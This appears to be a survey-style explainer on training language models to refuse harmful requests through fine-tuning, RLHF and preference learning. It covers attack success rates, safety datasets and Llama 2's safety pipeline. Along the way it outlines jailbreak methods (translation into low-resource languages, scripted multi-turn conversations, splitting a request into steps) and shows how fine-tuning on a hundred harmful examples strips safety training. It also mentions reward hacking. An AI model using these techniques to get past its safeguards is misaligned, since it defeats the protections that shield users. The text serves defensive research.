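# Training language models to refuse harmful requests: fine-tuning, RLHF and repeated retraining as a defence against jailbreaks

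## What refusal training is and why defenders change the weights

Refusal training is any change developers make to a language model's weights so that it declines harmful requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. Developers can also write rules into the instructions that accompany every conversation or put filters around the model, and most use several of these methods at once. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, a press account of the International AI Safety Report, describes developers who train a model to refuse and then filter its inputs and outputs after release. Unlike the other methods, refusal training builds the protection into the model itself.

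### How a model becomes an assistant

A large language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. The model's weights are the numbers inside the function, often many billions of them. To produce an answer, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to bring the probabilities closer to what the developer wants.

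*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the usual order of training, using OpenAI's InstructGPT as an example. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous quantity of raw internet text, most of it of low quality. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but does not consistently answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on the same prediction task, using a small, carefully written set of prompts with ideal answers. Next, people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant's weights so that its answers score well with the reward model. These last three steps are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

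Models mostly learn to refuse in the later stages of training. Pretraining text inevitably includes harmful material, so a base model may well be able to reproduce it. Fine-tuning and RLHF make harmful answers less likely without necessarily deleting the knowledge behind them. Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers can target these later stages to recover what the developer tried to suppress.

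### Jailbreaks and the people who attempt them

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give harmful help that its developers trained it to refuse. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack as turning a plain harmful request, P, into another prompt, P′, to which the model returns a response, R. A judge, which may be a person, a keyword rule or another model, then compares R with P and returns 1 if the attack succeeded or 0 if it failed. The judge compares R with P rather than P′ because the attacker gains nothing if the request is so well disguised that the model answers a different, harmless question.

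How hard a jailbreak is depends on the attacker's access to the model. Most attackers can only send text through a chat window or programming interface and read the replies, though they can still try thousands of variations and use another language model to write them. Some services also return the probabilities of the output tokens, which helps a good deal because the attacker can see when a change of wording makes compliance slightly more likely, even while the model still refuses. An attacker who has the full weights can calculate directly which changes to a prompt would weaken a refusal, or can retrain the model instead. Retraining can take little data and computing time. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) recounts an early result in which 100 harmful examples and under an hour on a single graphics processor made safety-trained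 models markedly easier to jailbreak.

Security researchers call attackers black-box if they know almost nothing about a model's internals, white-box if they know everything, and grey-box if they fall in between. The boundaries aren't strict, and keeping a model's weights secret doesn't limit outsiders to guesswork. Vassilev and colleagues point out that a public fine-tuning service lets customers modify a model's parameters even though nobody can download them. An attacker can also develop a prompt on a model with public weights and then try it on a closed model, where it sometimes works.

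A claim that a model is robust needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Chouldechova and colleagues ask for a definition of success, the range of harmful requests in question, and the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's resources.

### Attack success rate

The usual yardstick is the attack success rate (ASR). Yi and colleagues give the formula

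ASR = N_success / N_total

where N_total is the number of jailbreak prompts and N_success the number that worked. It looks too simple to go wrong, but a good deal depends on what the researcher counts. Suppose a tester has 100 harmful requests and tries each one 10 times, and that every attempt has an independent 5% chance of success. About 50 of the 1,000 attempts will work, for an ASR of 5% per attempt. About 40 of the 100 requests will give way at least once, for an ASR of 40% per request. Both figures describe the same model on the same day.

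If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that did not account for this. It reported success rates of 89% for one attack and 31% for another, but used the best of 392 responses to each request for the first attack and a single response for the second. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try produces at least one success 98% of the time. The team also tested Llama 2 7B Chat, a Meta model from 2023, without a jailbreak. They gave the model 160 plain requests 50 times each, at a setting that makes its choice of words more random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once.

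Errors by the judge also distort the attack success rate (ASR). Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case where attacks succeed half the time against each of two models, and the judge classifies about 80% of each model's responses correctly. The judge's mistakes are mostly false alarms on one model and mostly missed successes on the other, so the expected ASRs are 60% and 46%. A reader would wrongly conclude that the second model was safer.

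The choice of attacks matters at least as much as the arithmetic. A static attack set is a fixed list of known attacks, chosen without regard to the defence being tested, and is easy to run and repeat. An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted to beat a particular defence. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), which proposes a jailbreak detector, clearly specifies an adaptive attacker who has the model's parameters and gradients as well as the deployed detector, and optimises the attack against both model and detector. A low ASR on a static set shows that known attacks now rarely succeed, but it is weak evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who has studied it.

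### Prompt-level and model-level defences

In their survey, Yi and colleagues divide defences into two classes, according to whether the defence modifies the protected model. Prompt-level defences act on the input text and leave the model unchanged. Some detect and block suspicious prompts, some scramble or rephrase a prompt to disrupt any jailbreak it contains, and some add safety rules to the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator places before the user's text. These defences suit a defender who cannot change the weights, and one of them can serve many models. Model-level defences, as the survey defines them, leave the prompt unchanged and fine-tune the model so that it refuses harmful requests.

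The survey's list of model-level defences does not fit that definition. By Yi and colleagues' own descriptions, only two of the five defences involve training the protected model.

| Model-level defence in the survey | How it works | Changes the protected model's weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Trains on examples of safe behaviour, such as harmful requests paired with refusals | Yes |
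| RLHF | Trains the model towards answers that people prefer | Yes |
| Gradient and logit analysis | Uses the model's gradients to flag a suspect prompt, or alters token probabilities while the model writes | No |
| Refinement | Has the model review and correct its own answer | No |
| Proxy defence | Hands the checking to a separate guard model | No |

Gradient checks, changes to decoding (the step that turns probabilities into text) and guard models are therefore not refusal training. A guard model has usually had safety training itself, but it doesn't change the weights of the model it protects. Later surveys have revised this division. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps it almost unchanged but moves guard models into a third class.

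Yi and colleagues use "refinement" to mean self-correction at run time, in which the model drafts an answer, checks it, and rewrites it if it looks harmful. This doesn't change the weights, so the correction doesn't carry over to the next conversation. Developers also refine a model by finding its failures, retraining it on them, and repeating the process. From here on, "refinement" means these repeated rounds of retraining.

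### Does changing the weights generalise better?

Fine-tuning stores the safety behaviour in the parameters and adds very little to the cost of running the model, as Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) observe in *SoK*. A larger claimed benefit is protection against attacks that nobody has seen yet. Yi and colleagues write that, where defenders can modify the weights, model-level defence "helps the safety guardrail to generalize better". They reason that a prompt-level defence applies one specific strategy to malicious input, while a model-level defence draws on the robustness of the model itself.

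A filter that blocks prompts made of improbable strings of characters will stop attacks that look like gibberish but miss attacks in fluent English. Training changes the computation that runs on every input, so a trained model could in principle refuse a harmful request in a disguise that no developer had thought of. It should do so if it has learned to react to the harm in a request, but it will not if it has learned to react to phrases that happened to be common in the training examples.

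Yi and colleagues offer no experiment or citation for the sentence, and other remarks in their survey fit poorly with it. They say that system prompts, a prompt-level method, can adapt to different attacks at low cost, though a purpose-built attack can break them. They also concede that attackers can undo SFT and RLHF with a few harmful examples. Wong, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations*, present the idea more cautiously, as an aim of model-level methods, which try to make safety hold "across unseen attacks". To support the word "better", a researcher has to test a trained model and a prompt-level defence on the same unfamiliar material. Material can be unfamiliar in at least four ways, and a model may pass on one and fail on another.

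To test whether refusal training generalises to new harmful subjects, a developer might train a model to refuse requests about weapons and fraud, then test it on stalking, which the training examples never covered. The test is valid only if the held-out requests are ones the model should refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten supposedly forbidden prompts about political activities from a published test set against OpenAI's usage policy. They judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two plainly acceptable, so a model that answers those last two has not failed to generalise.

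Some jailbreaks keep the harmful aim of a request and change only its wording or language. Yi and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment on GPT-4 in which translating English requests into languages with little training data raised the bypass rate from under 1% to 79%. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) treats this as a problem of invariance, meaning that the model should give a disguised request the same refusal it gives the plain one. Its training data pair 100 harmful requests with disguised versions, and its test uses 100 different requests in the same format. The test shows whether the training carries over to new requests, but provides less evidence about styles of disguise absent from training. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model became more vulnerable to most kinds of unfinished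 text left out of its safety tuning after it was tuned on three other kinds. The paper attributes this to the model having learned surface patterns.

A new kind of attack uses a method absent from the training examples, such as an automated search for character strings when the examples contained only role-play. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports encouraging results against such attacks. Its method learns which of a model's attention heads (components that move information between tokens) to rescale, which makes it a borderline case of refusal training. When trained only on plain harmful requests, without jailbreaks, it rejected 96.44% of attacks on average. Adding two families of jailbreak to the training raised this only to 96.58%. Over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests, was about 10% in both cases. However, an opponent who adapts to the defence is harder to resist than an unfamiliar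 family of attacks, so a good average against unfamiliar attacks cannot replace a test against an adaptive opponent.

Much refusal training uses short exchanges, a request followed by an answer. Users may instead spread a request over a long conversation, so that no single message looks alarming. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing on the expert assessment of that name, notes that people can still obtain harmful output by breaking a request into smaller steps. Agents differ even more from the short exchanges used in training. An agent is a model that plans, uses software tools, keeps a memory and acts over many steps, so harmful instructions can reach it through a web page or a stored note as well as from the user. *SoK* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreaks in agents, separately measures whether a model refuses plain harmful requests, whether it withstands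 jailbreaks, and whether the agent built on it stays secure. Strength in refusing plain requests did not guarantee resistance to jailbreaks. The experiments tested defences added at run time to two fairly small models. They showed that an agent could give a harmless final answer even after its planning, memory or tool use had gone wrong. An attack success rate (ASR) based only on final answers would count that run as a successful defence.

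## Choosing examples and teaching refusal by supervised fine-tuning

Developers usually start refusal training with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on harmful prompts paired with the answers they want the model to give. The same procedure can teach a model to summarise or translate, so what it teaches about safety depends mostly on the examples.

### From a content policy to a training set

Before collecting examples, a developer has to decide what the model should refuse. A content policy lists the kinds of harmful request and the response each should get. The responses may differ, because a user who mentions self-harm needs a better response than the curt refusal that suits a request for malware. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) document the whole process for a public dataset in *STAR-1*. They chose eight categories, based on earlier research and the usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic,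 and wrote an objective and a set of rules for each.

The team then pooled 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 existing sources. Some were written by people, and others were generated by language models or from templates. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates left 40,961. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, assigned each instruction to one or more categories. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was given the relevant policy and wrote a chain of reasoning and an answer. GPT-4o then scored the results on safety, use of the right rules and soundness of reasoning. Only 2,368 got full marks on all three. The team removed examples from the most heavily represented categories and sources until 1,000 remained.

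Using a model to write the answers is cheap. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini rewrite about 3,000 answers as refusals for roughly $0.70. Human writers cost far more, but they can think about borderline requests and don't pass on another model's mistakes about which requests to refuse. As a compromise, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, had GPT-3.5-turbo write the safe answers and reviewed them by hand.

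A model copies the manner of the answers it is trained on as well as their content, whoever wrote them. Bianchi and colleagues examined a chat model whose training mix included an older set of Anthropic conversations, in which the assistant sometimes dodges a harmful question instead of refusing it. The chat model did the same, often responding to malicious instructions by saying it didn't understand the question.

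The dataset also needs harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill weeds. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for harmless variants of their 1,000 prompts and kept 915 after filtering. When they added these to the training set, the share of alarming but harmless test prompts that two models accepted rose from 68.9% to 78.1%, but the models' average safety rate fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

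Finally, the developer mixes in ordinary instructions and answers so that the model keeps training on useful tasks. Developers usually set the proportions by trial and error. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) handles the balance more formally. It makes helpfulness the training goal, subject to one constraint on safety and another against refusing safe prompts.

### What the training loss does

SFT works by reducing a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the desired answer a low probability. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) writes the SFT loss over a mixed dataset in the standard way. In plain notation,

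L(θ) = − average over (x, y) in D of Σ_t log π_θ(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1))

where x is the prompt, y the desired answer, y_t its t-th token and π_θ the probability that the model assigns with weights θ. D combines the general examples with the safety examples. Bhardwaj and Poria (2023), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models using Chain of Utterances for Safety-Alignment*, count the loss only on the assistant's tokens. The model reads the attacker's side of a conversation but gets no practice in writing it.

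Suppose the model gives the first three tokens of a refusal probabilities of 0.10, 0.80 and 0.90. The losses on these tokens are −ln 0.10 = 2.30, −ln 0.80 = 0.22 and −ln 0.90 = 0.11, which add up to 2.63. This total is the negative logarithm of the probability of all three tokens together, 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.072. If training raises the first token's probability to 0.95, the loss on that token falls to 0.05.

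Most of the loss in this example comes from the first token, where the model either starts to refuse or starts to comply. Each training step raises the correct token's raw score in proportion to 1 − p, which for the first token falls from 0.90 at the start of training to 0.05 at the end. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, further training on this example changes it little.

The formula treats a refusal and a recipe the same way, with no term for harm, so the model has to learn from the examples which prompts call for which kind of answer. A harmful answer becomes less likely only because the probabilities must add up to 1. An equally good refusal with different wording gets no credit. The model also trains only on continuing desired answers, so it gets no practice in stopping a harmful answer that it has begun to write. Some developers therefore add examples in which the refusal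 comes later in the answer.

### Safety-Tuned LLaMAs

In 2023 many open instruction-following models had learned from datasets with almost no safety examples. To measure how much a few would help, Bianchi and colleagues added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions from the public Alpaca dataset. For the harmful prompts in these examples, they had GPT-3.5-turbo rephrase Anthropic's published red-team questions as instructions. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on the mixtures and found similar patterns in all three.

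Without safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions. A separate model scored the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 4, and the scores began to fall with 100 safety examples. Between 500 and 1,000 were enough for a substantial reduction. General ability hardly changed. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, was 77.16% without safety data and 77.09% with 2,000 examples. But the model with 2,000 examples responded too cautiously to more than half of 50 harmless prompts, including some that just used words like "kill" or "shoot". Bianchi and colleagues suspected this was because the training set had too few harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones.

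The wording of the training prompts also mattered. When the safety examples were questions ("How do I…?"), the model complied with harmful instructions ("Write a guide to…") more often than when the examples were instructions on the same subjects. This casts some doubt on the claim that defences in the weights generalise well, since the test changed little more than the grammar. Mixing the two forms worked about as well as using instructions alone, and is an easy precaution.

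*Discern Truth from Falsehood* attributes to this experiment the rule of thumb that training data with about 5% refusal examples produces safe answers to about 95% of harmful prompts. The 2023 paper recommends about 3%, and it reports harm mainly as average scores, which can't be converted into a share of safe answers. Its tests used direct requests and no jailbreaks, and Bianchi and colleagues expected expert attackers to find ways around the training.

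### Training on red-team conversations

Bhardwaj and Poria tried training on conversations that more closely resemble an attack. They had ChatGPT write 1,960 harmful questions and then play both sides of conversations about them. One speaker approached the subject indirectly over several turns, while the other stayed helpful but safe. This produced 9,536 safe conversations, and they then used a jailbreak to obtain 7,356 harmful counterparts.

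They trained Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, in two ways. The first used 7,356 safe conversations, about 13,400 helpful questions and answers, and 20,790 ordinary chats to limit forgetting. The second began with 200 steps that also penalised the model for giving harmful answers a high probability. Two controls, the original Vicuna and a version trained further on ordinary chats alone, separate the effect of the safety data from that of extra training. The figures below are attack success rates (ASRs) per request on 200 harmful questions, with GPT-4 as judge.

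| Model | Plain request | Prompt for step-by-step reasoning | Scripted-conversation jailbreak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Vicuna-7B | 2.5% | 53.2% | 87.5% | 47.7% |
| Extra ordinary chats | 9.5% | 46.5% | 86.0% | 47.3% |
| Safe conversations | 1.5% | 48.5% | 76.5% | 42.1% |
| Safe conversations, with harmful ones penalised first | 5.0% | 57.0% | 85.5% | 49.2% |

Training on the safe conversations helped, but three-quarters of the scripted jailbreaks still succeeded. Additional ordinary chats worked slightly better than the safety data against the reasoning prompt. Penalising harmful answers made the average result worse than leaving the model unchanged, even though the model became better at picking the harmless answer in a multiple-choice test.

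Bhardwaj and Poria blame unstable training. A penalty on harmful text can raise the loss on a harmful answer without limit, and raising it too far made the model stop producing text altogether. They had to reverse the penalty whenever that loss exceeded 1.0.

### How many examples, and how varied?

In 2025, Pham and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* data, again adding safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions. They compared randomly chosen safety examples with a balanced set that drew evenly from different harm categories and used only clear refusals of harmful requests. The harm score runs from 0 to 4, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack-enhanced prompts from a static benchmark that got an unsafe answer.

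| Safety examples added | Harm score, random | Harm score, balanced refusals | ASR, random | ASR, balanced refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.37 | – | about 58% | – |
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Careful selection helps most at around 150 examples. By 500 a random sample does nearly as well, presumably because it covers most categories by chance. Gains were small after that, while needless refusals continued to rise. (The paper's abstract advertises a 41% cut in harmfulness from 0.05% extra data. The matching result used 100 examples on top of 20,000, which is 0.5%.)

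The quality of training examples can matter more than their number. Wang and colleagues compared their 1,000 examples with SafeChain, an earlier set of 40,000 that also includes written reasoning. Two small reasoning models had an average safety rate about 21 percentage points higher when trained on the smaller set. Filtering explains part of the difference, since training on 1,000 examples that GPT-4o scored lower gave a safety rate about 12 points below that from the top-scoring 1,000. More data can still help when the first set is too narrow. *Every Sample Counts* reports that constraints learned from a 30,000-example dataset failed to generalise, and the researchers switched to a collection of 330,000 examples in 14 categories.

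At the other extreme, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, used a single example. They took safety-trained models and damaged that training by fine-tuning them on 100 harmful questions and answers, which raised Llama 3.1 8B's ASR on plain harmful requests from 1.5% to 95.5%. Fine-tuning on one refusal for ten passes then reduced it to zero. More refusals added little safety and made the models somewhat worse at other tasks. The result also depended on the kind of refusal. On Llama 2 7B Chat, a general one about bypassing security left an ASR of at most 0.3%, while one about malware left 16.4%.

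Zhang and colleagues explain the result with the gradient, the direction in which an example would move the weights. A weight update can have many independent directions, but 20 of them accounted for 92% of the refusal gradient's squared size in Llama 3.1 8B. The gradients from single general refusals also overlapped heavily with the average over a set, so one refusal moves the weights in much the same direction as hundreds would.

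This result applies to restoring refusals and doesn't show how to teach them. Mistral 7B, which began with an ASR of 23.6%, ended at 16.4% after the same repair. The single example was also found by searching through 256 candidates. A developer starting from a model without safety training will probably need hundreds of examples, as in Pham and colleagues' table.

### Bare refusals or written reasons

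Short refusals are easy to write and leave little room for error. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a study of agents, rotates only eight stock refusals across 80 harmful prompts and pairs 80 harmless instructions with normal answers. A longer answer can point the user to legitimate help, and a chain of reasoning can show why the request breaks a rule. In principle, this gives the model something more general to learn than an opening phrase.

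Wang and colleagues tested this by deleting the reasoning from their 1,000 examples and leaving the final answers. This change lowered the safety rates of three reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, by an average of 18.5 points. The drop was 36.2 points for the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and 5.1 points for one with 8 billion. Written reasons seem to matter more against disguised requests. In the 8-billion-parameter model, deleting them lowered the safety rate on plain forbidden requests from 100% to 98.1%, and on a fixed set of jailbreaks from 92.8% to 82.8%.

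Training on answers without reasoning worked better for three standard models, which answer directly. On the same jailbreaks, Llama 3.1 8B had a safety rate of 99.6% when trained without the reasoning and 87.2% when trained with it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar style disrupted safety behaviour the model already had. These safety rates don't count needless refusals, however, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. On present evidence, it makes sense to include reasoning in the training examples only for models that reason before answering.

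### Forgetting, and how much of the model to change

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can damage skills that the examples don't exercise, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Sometimes the cause is simply that the training answers are short. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) trains a model on 1,200 refusals, 600 general instructions and 600 school mathematics problems with worked solutions. Without the worked solutions, every training answer is only a line or two long. The model learns to answer in one line, and its accuracy in mathematics falls because it no longer writes out the steps.

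Other damage is harder to see, especially in average scores. Training on Wang and colleagues' full dataset lowered the scores of five reasoning models by only 1.1 points on average across five reasoning tests, and the largest model improved. But the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 73.8% to 68.3% on a programming test and from 46.7% to 40.0% on a mathematics competition, though the second drop is a difference of two answers out of 30. *MetaGDPO* (2025) used the same data in its own comparison and found that training on it improved safety but hurt general usefulness.

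Severe forgetting can make a model look safe, because a model that can't write a coherent paragraph can't write usable instructions for a crime. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) gives examples of fine-tuned models answering safety questions incoherently, which makes the judge's verdicts unreliable. Developers therefore need to test ordinary skills alongside safety and read some of the answers.

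Mixing in ordinary data is one protection. Another is to restrict how far the weights can move. In full fine-tuning every weight can change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original weight matrix W and trains a small correction:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

For a matrix with d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k. The rank r limits how many independent directions the correction can use, and α sets its scale. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, but a rank-1 correction has only 8,192 trainable numbers. Training with LoRA therefore takes far fewer computing resources. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* used LoRA with rank 4.

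If refusal needs only a few directions, as Zhang and colleagues' gradients suggest, a low-rank update (LoRA) should teach it without much effect on most other skills. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) tested this by fine-tuning three reasoning models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on harmful requests paired with direct refusals. Full fine-tuning made the models much safer but worse at reasoning. LoRA made them similarly safe and kept their reasoning close to its original level, and rank 1 was enough.

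They also worked out a simplified linear model of why this happens. If the correction has Δ more ranks than the new task needs, the loss on the old task is at most about C × Δ/d_base, where C is a constant that sets the scale of the loss and d_base measures how many directions the old skill is spread across. With three surplus ranks, the maximum loss is about 2.5% of C for a skill spread over 118.5 directions and 19% for one spread over 15.5. In this model, reasoning survives because it is spread across many directions.

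The theory predicts that LoRA will protect simpler skills less well. Consistent with this, Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that LoRA offered no good compromise between safety and usefulness in a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose main skill was following instructions. Low-rank fine-tuning is a sensible first choice for a reasoning model, but a developer should compare it with full fine-tuning before relying on it. The comparison does not show which method resists attack better. Xue and Mirzasoleiman left jailbreaks out of their tests because stopping them usually takes defences beyond safety fine-tuning.

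## Rewarding good refusals with preference learning and reinforcement learning

Unlike supervised fine-tuning (SFT), preference learning rewards good refusals that are worded differently from the training example, because it trains the model on comparisons between answers. It also makes bad answers useful as training data. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* points out that comparisons are also easier and cheaper to collect than expert demonstrations.

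### Turning comparisons into a score

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard RLHF procedure. After SFT, a model writes two answers to a prompt x, and a person marks one as preferred (y_w) and the other as rejected (y_l). The reward model r(x, y) learns from these choices to give any answer a single score. It is often a copy of the language model with a new output layer that produces the score.

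To connect scores with choices, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a person prefers y_w to y_l as

P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the set D of comparisons:

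L(r) = − average over (x, y_w, y_l) in D of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Suppose the reward model gives a polite refusal a score of 3 and a harmful answer a score of 1. The gap of 2 implies an 88% chance that a person prefers the refusal, since σ(2) = 0.88. If the person chose the refusal, the loss on this pair is −ln 0.88 = 0.13. Equal scores would give a probability of 50% and a loss of 0.69. Reversed scores would give a probability of 12% and a loss of 2.13, so pairs that the reward model scores in the wrong order change it most.

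The formula uses only the gap between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt would change nothing. A reward model trained this way can rank two answers without indicating whether either is safe. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models of that name, records that both answers were unsafe in 35% of the safety comparisons.

### Optimising the model without letting it drift

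Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual algorithm in the early work was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which changes the weights in small, controlled steps. The objective is to find the weights θ that

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Here E is the average over training prompts x and answers y that the model writes to them. π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability under a frozen reference model, normally the model produced by SFT. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over the answers the model now writes. It is zero if the two models behave identically and grows as their probabilities diverge. β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

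The training program subtracts β × log(π_θ/π_ref) from the score of each answer. If training has made an answer 10 times as likely as it was under the reference model, the logarithm is 2.3, so with β = 0.1 the program subtracts 0.23 from the score. Meta set β much lower for Llama 2, at 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones.

Without the penalty, the model could start producing kinds of answer that were absent from the reward model's training data and that the reward model scores inaccurately. It may then learn to give answers that score highly but that people dislike, which is called reward hacking. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty keeps answers varied, since otherwise the model may settle on one high-scoring answer. A stock refusal is a likely candidate because it suits a great many harmful prompts.

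### Why one reward is not enough

A full answer to a dangerous question is both helpful and harmful. *Llama 2* gives examples of responses that received very different scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, from two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. An explanation of how Ponzi schemes work scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. A refusal to help someone cheat customers by selling them broken cars scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety.

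People asked for one overall verdict on such answers must decide how much each quality matters, and they disagree about that. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) at Peking University found that crowdworkers agreed with one another 61.65% of the time when they gave a single overall preference. When they judged the two qualities separately, agreement rose to 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety. The researchers also checked a tenth of the labels, and approved at least 90% of them when the judgements were separate but below 80% when they were combined.

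Both teams therefore collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harm, and trained a separate model on each. Meta switched between the two models' scores depending on the prompt and answer, while Dai and colleagues maximised helpfulness subject to a limit on harm.

### Llama 2's safety pipeline

Meta's 2023 report on Llama 2 is old for the field but unusually detailed. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons and added public datasets. Helpfulness data made up 10% of the training data for its safety reward model, which made the model more accurate on pairs where both answers were safe.

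The two reward models had less distinct skills than one might expect. On Meta's safety test set, the safety model picked the answer that people preferred 64.5% of the time, against 62.8% for the helpfulness model. It did much better when the choice was clear, with 94.3% on pairs where people rated one answer significantly better. Meta then combined the scores as follows:

R(x, y) = R_s(x, y) if x is tagged as a safety prompt or R_s(x, y) < 0.15
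R(x, y) = R_h(x, y) otherwise

R_s is the safety score and R_h the helpfulness score. On the safety test set, 89% of the answers with R_s below 0.15 were unsafe, but this threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe answers. The scheme therefore depended heavily on correct tags, because if the threshold performed similarly elsewhere, nearly half the unsafe answers to untagged prompts were rewarded for helpfulness alone.

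Meta began the safety training with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Annotators wrote prompts to draw out unsafe behaviour, varying the subject and the style of attack, and then wrote safe answers to them. After a few thousand demonstrations, Meta switched entirely to RLHF because the model's safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's.

In the RLHF stage, annotators wrote more adversarial prompts and chose the safest of several answers. Meta collected these comparisons in weekly batches and used its latest chat models to write the answers, since a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on kinds of answers it hasn't seen. The first four versions used rejection sampling, in which the largest model wrote several answers to each prompt and Meta fine-tuned on the one with the highest reward. The fifth version added PPO.

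Meta also used context distillation. It put a safety instruction in front of an adversarial prompt, collected the model's safer answer, and trained the model to give that answer without the instruction. The instruction sometimes made a good answer vague and preachy, so Meta kept the new answer only if the safety reward model scored it higher than the original.

More than 350 people then attacked successive versions, and Meta trained on what they found. For the 7-billion-parameter model, prompts that produced a violation fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per tester per hour. Because the testers could change tactics, this drop is better evidence than a score on a static attack set. However, the average tester still found a new violation about every two hours.

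#### How much safety data?

To measure the effect of safety data, Meta trained six versions of its model on about 900,000 helpfulness examples plus 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. As the amount of safety data increased, the average safety score rose steadily and the worst answers gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score stayed about the same, which Meta attributed to the large amount of helpfulness data.

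Both scores came from Meta's own reward models, and an average can hide large differences between individual answers. The report also shows how the versions answered a request for rude jokes for a comedy roast, where the guest of honour expects insults.

| Share of the safety data | What the model did | Safety score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Gave an insulting joke | 0.05 | 0.65 |
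| 10% | Gave a milder joke with a caution | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| 25% | Declined, then offered gentle jokes | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| 50% | Declined and gave general advice | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| 100% | Declined and gave general advice | 0.93 | 0.38 |

For this request, the first quarter of the safety data made the answer nearly as safe as the full set did, and the rest only made it less useful. On Meta's ordinary helpfulness prompts, the model needlessly refused only about 0.05% of the time, even with all the safety data. Needless refusals were much more common on 210 borderline prompts that only looked dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack, and they increased with the amount of safety data.

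#### Gains and costs

For the final test, three raters judged each answer to about 2,000 adversarial prompts, and the majority decided whether it broke the safety rules. The Llama 2 chat models broke them about as often as the other models tested, or less often. Falcon, a rival open model, and the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model both broke the rules in about 4% of cases, but Falcon mostly wrote only a sentence or two and got much lower overall ratings, which shows why such a test should also measure helpfulness. On a separate automatic test, the share of toxic answers from the largest Llama 2 model fell from 24.60% before fine-tuning to 0.01% afterwards.

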